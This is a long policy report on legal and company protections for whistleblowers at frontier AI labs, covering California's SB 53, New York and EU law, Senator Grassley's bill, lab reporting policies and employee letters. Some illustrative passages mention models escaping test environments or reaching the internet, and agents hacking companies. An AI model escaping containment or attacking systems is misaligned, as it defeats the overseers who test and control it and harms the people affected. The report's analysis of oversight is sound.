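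Suppose a researcher reports a danger to the attorney general, and two months later the company dismisses her for sending a confidential file to her personal email account, which she did. If five of ten other employees who had done the same had kept their jobs, the company would struggle to prove clearly that it would have dismissed her anyway, but if nine of the ten had lost their jobs, it would have a good defence. The company holds the records of those cases, so it makes sense for it to carry the burden of proof.

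She could also ask a judge for an injunction, which might keep her in her job while the case continued. The judge would have to consider whether her dismissal might frighten other covered employees. If the judge granted the injunction, it would stay in force during any appeal by the company. The company could still discipline her for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim.

SB 53 lets a court award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins. It doesn't set out how much lost pay or equity the employee can recover, though remedies under other laws remain available. It also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, which may matter to staff working on military projects.

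#### The general whistleblower statute

LawAI considers California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the most important existing protection for people at frontier labs. It covers employees in any job, including those SB 53 leaves out. They may report a suspected breach of federal, state or local law to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate it. They may also refuse to take part in illegal activity. Devin Kim is using the statute against xAI.

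The burden of proof is the same as under SB 53, but a California law called SB 497 gives an extra advantage to employees who are punished soon after speaking up. If the punishment comes within 90 days of a protected report, a court presumes it was retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. The presumption would apply to someone who reported a breach on June 1 and lost her job on August 15. If she lost it on September 15 instead, she could still try to prove her case, but without the presumption.

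The general statute, section 1102.5, doesn't protect a warning about a danger that breaks no law. But SB 53 has made the statute more useful to AI staff by creating new rules that labs must follow. The engineer who noticed the disabled monitor might not be a covered employee under SB 53, but could report it under section 1102.5 if the lab had promised in its framework to keep the monitor running.

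#### New York

Most state laws protect only reports of illegality, and Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also protects reports of activity that an employee reasonably believes poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law sets no minimum number of deaths and covers former employees and individual contractors. Employees must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for emergencies and for employers who already know and will not act.

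A researcher in a lab's New York office may therefore have better protection than a colleague doing the same work in San Francisco. Most frontier lab staff work in California, so the difference helps relatively few of them.

### The European directive and the AI Office's tool

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act extended it to breaches of that act from August 2, 2026. Before then, the directive protected someone who reported a breach of the AI Act only if the same conduct also broke another law it covered, such as the rules on product safety or personal data.

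An employee must still report a breach, not just a danger. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A developer that ignores a large risk may therefore be breaking the law, even if it has made no promise about that risk in its own policies. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it.

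The EU's whistleblower directive protects current and former staff, job applicants, shareholders and people working for a company's contractors and suppliers. Companies with at least 50 workers need an internal reporting channel, but people may go straight to the authorities. A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Once a person shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. Unlike in California, the person doesn't first have to show that the report contributed to the harm.

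The directive also protects people who go public if they have already reported a breach to the authorities without getting appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. The same protection applies if they have good reason to think that the authorities would ignore the problem or that reporting it to them would lead to retaliation. The California and New York laws described above have no equivalent.

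The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened its own reporting tool in November 2025. A person can anonymously submit a report and supporting documents through an encrypted website in any official EU language. The office can then send questions and progress updates to a secure inbox, where the person can reply, still anonymous. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, call the tool the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. Two of them advised on the tool, so they aren't neutral judges of its importance.

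Anyone can use the tool to send a tip about a model sold in Europe, but legal protection doesn't extend as easily beyond the EU. Member states implement the directive through national law, so a researcher in DeepMind's Paris office could rely on French law if Google dismissed her. An OpenAI researcher in San Francisco would probably have trouble persuading an American court to apply it. DeepMind's London staff also work outside the EU.

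### Senator Grassley's bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would cover reports of any breach of federal law connected with AI, and of a company's failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

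This standard is much broader than SB 53's. A model that gave dangerous medical advice and seemed likely to kill ten people would not meet the California threshold, but it could meet this one. The danger still has to be specific. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he complained that the labs were racing towards superintelligence, a complaint that might be too general. An employee who reported that a particular model had twice escaped its test environment, and that nobody had fixed the cause, would have a stronger case.

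Security weaknesses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system are covered separately. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about this sort of problem at OpenAI, and he says it led the company to dismiss him in 2024.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress, or to a supervisor or someone else inside the company able to deal with the problem. As in California, it would not protect them for talking to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

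#### Complaints and compensation

Someone punished for a report would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department made no final decision within 180 days, the person could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The employee would have to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

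A whistleblower would have up to six years to sue, or three years from learning the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. But the initial complaint would follow the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which normally allows only 90 days. If that limit applied, a researcher dismissed on October 1 would have to complain by December 30, and missing that date could also bar the lawsuit.

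An employee who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. It isn't certain that back pay would include equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer with that median pay, half of it in equity, were out of work for a year, doubling only her salary would give her about $557,000, which is what she would have earned anyway. Doubling her equity as well would give her about $1.1 million.

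Employees could not waive these rights in an employment contract or exit agreement. A company also could not force an employee to go through arbitration, a private process that usually keeps disputes out of public view, before seeking relief under the law.

### What advocates and industry want changed

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that an employee would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company handled it badly. The company could then point to almost any response, such as a meeting or a minor software fix, and say the employee was not protected. They know of no other federal whistleblower law with this wording and expect years of litigation over what it means.

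Congress would do better to remove the phrase. An unnecessary report would take up some of a regulator's time, but an employee who kept quiet because she wasn't sure what counted as an appropriate response could leave a real danger unreported. Managers who promptly repair a serious flaw have done what everyone wants, and may reasonably ask what an employee would be reporting. But the law would only stop the company from punishing the employee, and wouldn't penalise it for having had the flaw.

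They also worry about the people who evaluate models for labs. A METR researcher who discovers that a lab has hidden its worst test results works for METR, not the lab, and may have no protection if the lab retaliates. Sarbanes-Oxley once had a similar gap. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the law, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court held that it also covered contractors' employees.

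Other proposed changes would make the bill stronger than California law in some ways and bring it level in others:

- cover breaches of state AI laws, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, since the bill covers only federal law;
- state plainly that back pay includes equity;
- presume retaliation within 90 days of a report, and let courts intervene before a case is over;
- protect employees whose right to stay in the country depends on a visa sponsored by the lab;
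- ban agreements that discourage reports, even if the company never enforces them;
- protect disclosures to the public when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent;
- fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation.

The ban on agreements that discourage whistleblowing would follow the securities rule that whistleblowers invoked against OpenAI in 2024. It is probably the most useful of these changes, because an employee who believes her contract forbids her to speak may never learn that it is void. A lab that spends $6 billion a year on employees' stock would hardly notice a $600,000 payout, which is 0.01% of that amount, but a 1% fine could reach $200 million at a company with $20 billion in revenue.

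Public disclosure is the hardest to settle because someone has to decide whether the other channels have failed, as with the "Right to Warn" letter. Gitau and colleagues would keep internal and official reporting as the default and exclude classified information. European law already sets similar conditions, but has applied them to the AI Act only since August.

Industry groups have said more about SB 53 than about Grassley's bill. According to a California Assembly analysis, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended, while Anthropic supported it. Those positions concerned the whole law, including its publication and incident-reporting duties, so they don't show how the groups viewed its employee protections.

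### The federal bills in December 2026

Congress had not enacted any of the federal proposals by December 8, 2026. Grassley's bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee on the day he introduced it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups urging the HELP chairman, Bill Cassidy, to back the bill. As of June 2026, the HELP Committee had taken no recorded action on it, according to *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us.

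That month Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. This gave them their best chance of a vote, because Congress almost always passes a defence bill and the amendment, unlike the 2025 bill, didn't have to get through Cassidy's committee. Sayidali and colleagues credit the amendment with covering contractors and providing meaningful remedies, but the 2025 bill already did both.

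It is uncertain whether the amendment survived. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on December 8 and described it as a product of the version the committee approved on June 16 and the version the House passed on July 22. The announcement doesn't list the amendments the negotiators kept. An amendment that senators had proposed but never voted on would not automatically have been in either version.

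The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft on AI regulation, has its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues consider them a step forward "to an extent", but think Grassley's bill is stronger. The act appears to be the draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That draft would override state AI laws for three years.

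That could leave an employee in California worse off. She would gain a federal right to report some dangers but might lose parts of SB 53, including the anonymous reporting channel that leads to the board and the requirement that a lab follow its own framework. California's general whistleblower statute would be more likely to survive because it isn't an AI law, but she would have fewer state AI rules whose violation she could report. Grassley's bill contains no provision overriding state law.

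In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed by then.

### Three employees under each law

Three situations from OpenAI's recent history show how much these laws would help. In the first, a departing employee must sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose her vested equity. In the second, an employee warns executives that the company isn't monitoring its tests properly, and they overrule him. In the third, an employee loses her job for talking to an outside evaluator.

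In the table, "yes" means the law would forbid the company from punishing the employee, and a question mark means the answer is uncertain.

| Law | Leaver threatened with loss of vested equity | Employee whose warning about testing is overruled | Researcher dismissed for talking to an evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Partly (?): the company can't block reports to officials, but can forbid public criticism | Yes, if he is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic or breaches SB 53 | No, unless a protected report contributed |
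| California's general statute | Only if she has reported a suspected breach of law | Only if he reasonably suspected a breach of law | No, unless a protected report contributed |
| New York's section 740 | Only if she has reported a breach or a danger | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Probably not (?) |
| EU directive, for staff in the EU | Partly (?): she can't sign away her right to report a breach | Probably (?), but less clear for unreleased models | Probably not (?) |
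| Grassley's bill, not enacted | Partly (?): her equity is probably safe if she has made a protected report | Probably (?), depending on "appropriately respond" | No, unless a protected report contributed |

#### The leaver

These laws protect people who report something to the right recipient. The departing employee has not reported anything yet. Like Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024, she only wants to be free to criticise the company later, and none of these laws gives her a general right to do that.

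A careful company could add a sentence to its exit agreement allowing reports to the attorney general, regulators and Congress, and still make a departing employee choose between her equity and her freedom to speak to journalists. SB 53 may help her even less after she leaves, because it doesn't mention former employees. She might have a good claim under contract or wage law, but that is uncertain too. Gitau and colleagues cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court held that stock options were not wages.

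She would be better off if Grassley's bill were law and she had reported a danger to Congress before leaving. The bill covers former employees and forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which could plausibly include cancelling her units and excluding her from a tender offer. She would still have to prove that her report contributed to the decision.

#### The overruled employee

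The second employee does best because he warned people inside the company who could fix the problem. In California, his main difficulty would be showing that poor monitoring created a catastrophic risk or violated the company's framework. He could cite what models had done in earlier tests. In New York, he would need to show only a substantial and specific danger.

Under Grassley's bill, the executives' refusal would help him because it would be evidence that they had failed to respond appropriately. Oddly, the bill's wording could make his second email, sent after the refusal, safer than his first. If the company dismissed him after the first email, before anyone had decided what to do, it could argue that there was not yet a failure to report.

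In Europe he could argue that the company had neglected its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. But the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, and it largely exempts research and testing before that, so a court might decide that the act did not cover a test of an unreleased model.

These laws would let the employee take the warning to an official without losing his job, and in California he could also send it to the directors through the anonymous channel. None of them would make the executives change their minds. SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a large developer for up to $1 million for each violation of its rules, but it doesn't let him order a test to stop.

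#### The researcher who talked to an evaluator

The third employee has the weakest position, because none of these laws lists outside evaluators as recipients. There is a sensible reason for leaving them out. If anyone could set up a safety group and receive a lab's secrets under legal protection, a competitor could too.

She might still win if she had also made a protected report. Suppose she told her manager in August that the lab was breaking its SB 53 framework, and the company dismissed her in October, citing her messages to METR. Under California's general statute, a dismissal within 90 days of that report would be presumed to be retaliation. The company would have to show that it would have dismissed her over the messages alone. It would probably need to produce the rule she broke and its records of how it had treated others. The September posts on X by OpenAI's three dismissed researchers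 would not count as protected reports, because they were addressed to the public.

The EU directive might help an evaluator's own staff more than the researcher who talked to them. It covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, so a METR employee in Europe could report a lab's breach to the AI Office and have some protection if the lab retaliated. But the directive doesn't treat a researcher's private conversation with METR as a report to the authorities.

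Lawmakers could protect such conversations by adding only approved evaluators to the list of recipients, which would avoid opening a lab's secrets to everyone. California has begun to decide who those evaluators might be. In September 2026 its governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which, according to Lau and colleagues, set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. A lab could hardly object that a state-certified evaluator it had invited in was secretly a competitor, though it could still insist on rules about which secrets the evaluator may see.

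## Company reporting policies, equity guarantees and independent help

Without a new law, a lab can use its own policies and contracts to give up its power over employees' vested equity, let staff talk to an approved evaluator and put them in touch with its directors. But a lab can usually rewrite its policies, and outsiders can judge them only if the lab publishes them.

### What the labs publish

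In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. It replaced that three-page document with a 13-page one in January 2026. Anthropic has also published a policy, but it covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. As of late January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published none, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

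AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies and campaigns for labs to publish their reporting policies. The Information reported that an unnamed lab had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, which suggests that the lab resented the campaign.

An unpublished policy may still be a decent one. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) graded the labs in November 2025, before OpenAI's revision. These are some of its scores out of 10:

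| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers former staff, contractors and others | 3 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Easy for those people to find | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Explains how to report outside the company | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Average across all criteria | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Every lab scored below half marks overall. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) explains that Anthropic's good scores depend partly on its own answers to a survey. A researcher deciding whether to work there could not have checked those answers. Meta probably scored well for accessibility because some of its general rules on complaints are public. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, none of these labs publishes what happens to the complaints it receives.

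### A safety complaint at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows anyone who works for the company, including interns and contractors, to report a concern. In the EU, it extends this right to former employees, job applicants and shareholders where the law requires it. A safety concern can be any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology might harm someone, a far broader standard than the mass-casualty threshold in California's SB 53.

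OpenAI also promises not to punish people who report to Congress, a regulator or the police, and they don't have to tell the company first. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators. In a summary of the policy, OpenAI (2026) adds that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure.

OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than reports of misconduct. If an employee reports fraud, the company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. If an employee reports a dangerous model, the Compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. These reviewers can then close the matter or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the directors on the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI doesn't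 consider this a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

This procedure might not have helped the two employees who warned executives in the first half of 2026 about weak monitoring. Compliance could have found that senior executives had read the warning and weighed it against the release schedule. It could then have closed the case without anyone judging whether the executives were right.

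OpenAI's policy has no separate route for complaints about the chief executive. The company checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, and it may tell the board's Audit Committee about serious allegations, but the people who make those decisions work for the company he runs. AIWI also found no right of appeal, no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee and no plan to publish statistics. SB 53 requires regular updates to the employee who made the report and quarterly reports to directors. The policy doesn't promise either, though OpenAI may already provide them.

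Compliance also helps investigate employees. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosures to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels. The company reportedly suspected the three researchers of similar conduct before dismissing them in October. An employee who reports a safety concern may therefore be talking to the team that is looking for leaks. OpenAI also excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, an exception that a hostile manager could use.

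AIWI still considers this the most comprehensive policy at any frontier lab. It found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. But it warns that employees may be unable to enforce such a policy in court, since most work at will.

Anthropic offers an emergency alert system, a forum for suggesting safety improvements and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*. OpenAI's anonymous line accepts any safety concern, so it is better for reporting a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. However, Anthropic sends directors complaints about the executive in charge of its safety policy.

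AIWI cites research on retaliation cases against companies under federal whistleblower laws, which found that more than nine in ten of the whistleblowers had reported internally. This doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier, because most people report internally first. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their policies, says that three-quarters of recipients of Securities and Exchange Commission whistleblower awards had first tried to raise the problem at work.

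Labs could publish how many concerns they receive, how many reach directors, and how many of the people who raise them leave within a year. If 10 of 40 employees who reported concerns left (25%), compared with 10% of comparable colleagues, directors should find out why. One possible explanation is that unhappy employees may be more likely both to complain and to resign.

### Four promises about money

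Suppose a researcher has $2 million of vested equity, and another $1.2 million will vest over the next year at $100,000 a month. Her lab could make four promises that would let her speak up at less risk to that money.

#### No forfeiture of vested equity

The lab could protect the $2 million by giving up any power to cancel her vested units. OpenAI promised this to former employees in 2024, after its exit terms became public. A term in her equity contract would be safer than a promise, because the lab could not change it without her consent.

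A lab that guarantees an employee's vested equity would probably want an exception for stolen trade secrets. That exception should apply only after a court has ruled against her, or the lab could take her equity just by accusing her of a leak. Even with the guarantee, she would lose her unvested equity if she left, and she might have no way to sell the rest.

#### Equal access to tender offers

An employee who leaves a private lab needs the right to join its tender offers on the same terms as current staff, so that she can turn her vested units into cash. If current and former employees want to sell more than investors want to buy, the lab should cut everyone's sales by the same proportion.

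If investors want to buy $1 billion of units, and current employees offer $900 million and former employees offer $400 million, everyone then sells about 77% of what they offered. Former employees sell about $308 million, instead of the $100 million that OpenAI's 2024 priority rule could leave them.

Equal access to share sales would stop the lab from excluding a critic, but it would not require the lab to hold a sale. Equal access matters much less at a listed company such as Anthropic, where former staff can sell their shares on the stock market once any lockup ends.

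#### Continued vesting during an investigation

If the lab investigates her or her complaint, her equity should keep vesting until the investigation ends. Over a five-month investigation, another $500,000 would vest. Without this guarantee, the lab could save that money by dismissing her before investigating her complaint.

Some employees who expected to lose their jobs might file a weak complaint just to keep vesting. The lab could limit the promise to complaints filed before any notice of dismissal and cap it at six months. If it still dismissed her after five months, she would lose the remaining $700,000.

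New employees may have no vested equity, because companies often make them wait before the first units vest. The industry standard is 12 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI cut its wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December. The Decoder's *OpenAI drops equity waiting period to encourage risk-taking* reported that the company wanted new staff to worry less about being laid off before they received any shares. The change also means that employees who resign early over safety give up less equity. Jacob Coxon gave up all his equity when he left Anthropic two months before any of it would have vested.

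#### Legal costs in escrow

A lab could deposit, say, $200,000 in escrow for an employee who says it has retaliated against her. A neutral third party would hold the money and pay it out on agreed conditions. The employee would choose her own lawyer, and the third party would pay the bills without showing them to the lab, so she wouldn't have to drop a good case because she couldn't afford it. SB 53 lets courts award legal fees to employees who win, but a lawyer may want payment long before then.

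Companies routinely advance the legal costs of directors and executives who are sued over their work, and a company could do the same for an employee who brings a claim against it. To discourage hopeless claims, an independent lawyer could review each case after the first $25,000 in legal costs. The dispute could still last years, and the employee might lose.

#### What money cannot fix

A dismissed employee may also have to leave the country. Many foreign engineers in the United States hold H-1B visas, which normally give them up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. A lab could offer six months' paid notice to anyone who had raised a concern, but immigration authorities may not treat people as employed after they stop working.

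A lab also can't guarantee that a whistleblower will find another job. It can promise a neutral reference, but competitors may see a known critic as a risk. People with rare skills still seem to find work. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI publicly in 2024, and Daniel Ziegler signed the "Right to Warn" letter that year. Both were working at Anthropic by July 2026, according to the list of petition signatories in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). People who are easier to replace might have more trouble finding work.

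### Lawyers, grants and second opinions

AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious, because the company's lawyers have to protect the company. Hiring a lawyer helped a former OpenAI employee get the company to drop its threat to cancel his equity, but the company kept its power to exclude him from share sales.

AIWI's Contact Hub refers insiders to specialist nonprofits and to lawyers who work for free, and AIWI also offers grants for their legal defence. Psst.org, co-founded and directed by the California lawyer Jennifer Gibson, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry. If several employees separately report the same problem to an organisation like this, it can introduce them to one another, provided they all agree, so that none of them has to speak alone.

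Many employees aren't ready to accuse anyone and only want to know whether their worry is reasonable. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets them anonymously ask questions of an independent expert they help choose. An engineer who has seen a model reach the internet during a test could ask, without naming the lab or the model, whether it would be normal to continue such a test with no live monitoring. The engineer would have better grounds for a formal report if the expert says no, and would avoid a false alarm without revealing a secret if the expert explains why the test was safe.

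The service works best for questions the engineer can ask in general terms. A vague question may get a useless answer, but a precise one may reveal confidential details or who asked. Courts usually can't force people to disclose what they told their own lawyer, but a conversation with a technical expert normally has no such protection.

AIWI writes that the organisations in its Contact Hub have helped thousands of whistleblowers, presumably across all industries. There appear to be no public figures on how many lab employees have used Third Opinion or received a defence grant. Publishing an exact number could endanger people if it were only two or three, but AIWI could publish a range.

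### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Employees can also protect one another by speaking together. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow that progress, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet.

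An early copy of the list, which akrolsmir saved, has 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Willison (2026) noted that the total had reached 1,324 by early August, and Korbak and colleagues report that 394 OpenAI employees eventually signed.

Signing a statement is safer when many employees sign, because a company can't easily dismiss them all. If a lab dismissed three signatories at random, each would have a 30% chance of losing their job if ten people had signed, but less than a 1% chance if 394 had. A real employer would choose more carefully, so the best-known signatories would still be at more risk than the rest. Signing anonymously also reduces the risk, as does having senior colleagues on the list. At OpenAI, the senior signatories included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of safety, Saachi Jain, so a manager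 could hardly call the letter disloyal.

But the letter didn't really test this protection, because the companies supported the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories asked Washington to act and did not accuse their employers of anything.

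Their numbers were also much smaller than in November 2023, when about 97% of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless Altman returned. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a LinkedIn estimate that OpenAI had 10,473 employees in July 2026, which would mean fewer than 4% signed. By the same estimate, nearly 10% of Anthropic's employees signed on the first day.

A shared statement also doesn't protect someone who later speaks alone. Jasmine Wang signed and lost her job at OpenAI about two months later, though the company says this was not for speaking out. Coxon signed too, but felt he had to resign to say what he thought about the race between the labs.

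The organisers won this much support partly by keeping the statement mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, accused them of "softpedaling" the danger. thezvi agreed that the statement understated the risk, but thought blunter wording would have lost too many important signatures. The mild wording also made the statement less useful for holding any particular lab to account, because readers learned nothing new about conditions inside that lab.

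The letter probably made it easier to discuss a slowdown openly inside the labs. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, called such agreement among bitter rivals "striking" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The day after publication, Altman told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI.

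Its effect on policy is harder to judge. In a September statement (New York State Assembly, 2026), the sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the labs to work together to prevent a catastrophe. But they cited recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked companies, which had worried many people anyway. The White House Accord that month committed labs to working with an outside evaluator, but the signatories had asked for an international way to slow development, which is a much larger step.

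### A direct line to independent directors

An employee who sees a specific danger needs to reach someone who can stop it. The "Right to Warn" letter called for an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board. A stronger policy would also give independent directors their own investigators and budget, so they could check a warning without relying on the executives it concerned.

An employee would write to a small office that reports only to those directors. An investigator would reply within two days, read the relevant logs and interview the people involved. The office would report to the directors within two weeks, or the same day if a risky test or release is about to begin. The directors would then tell the employee what they had decided. No frontier lab is publicly known to have all of this. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the authority to act on what it learns but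 has no known staff of its own.

Under US rules for listed companies, an audit committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay for them. A safety committee could have the same rights. Five investigators at $600,000 each and $2 million for outside experts would cost $5 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of the around $6 billion OpenAI expected to spend on stock-based pay in 2025, according to The Decoder.

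Such an office could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, who relied heavily on screenshots that Mira Murati had supplied and Ilya Sutskever had arranged. An investigator could have asked Jason Kwon whether the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from a safety review, and then asked Altman for his side. Altman would have learned of the inquiry, which the directors feared, but they would have had at least one verified fact to show Microsoft and the staff.

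Access to the board alone could make things worse for the employee. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI fired him in 2024, rather than warning him, because of a memo he wrote about its security that reached board members. According to thezvi, he says interviewers had also questioned him about his team's loyalty to the company and what he did during the 2023 board crisis. To prevent this, a lab could require its independent directors to see the evidence and give their approval before it dismisses anyone who has used the direct line in the past year.

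#### Leaks, false alarms and office disputes

Executives could reasonably object that more people would see the lab's most valuable secrets. Investigators could limit this risk by working on the lab's own computers, which would record every file they opened. An employee could tell them where to find the evidence without copying it. Directors who run companies that buy from the lab or compete with it should not see the files.

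False alarms would be common even with careful staff. Suppose employees send 200 warnings a year and five are serious. If investigators correctly pass on 90% of the serious ones and wrongly pass on 10% of the rest, the directors receive about 24 cases, four or five of them serious. A committee could read that many, but it should not halt a release over every one. It could order a short delay while investigators check the most urgent cases.

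Someone might also use the reporting line against a rival or to avoid a deserved dismissal. Investigators could send purely personal disputes to human resources and give the accused person a chance to respond. The rules could leave knowingly false reports unprotected, as OpenAI's current policy does. But protection should not depend on being right, because then only employees with conclusive proof would dare to report.

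OpenAI argues that staff often resolve safety concerns best in ordinary discussion, because judging them takes a lot of context. This is sensible for most disagreements, and a researcher who took every one to the directors would soon lose her colleagues' trust. The lab could ask staff to raise concerns with their managers first, except when the danger is urgent or the complaint is about an executive.

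A lab that sets up such an office voluntarily can also close it. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) argues that under voluntary rules a lab shares only what it wants to. A lab could make its promise harder to withdraw by writing the right to contact directors into employment contracts. OpenAI could also add this right to its agreement with California's attorney general, who could then go to court if the company broke the agreement. Employees at Meta or xAI could have the same contractual right, but a controlling owner could still replace the directors who received their warnings.
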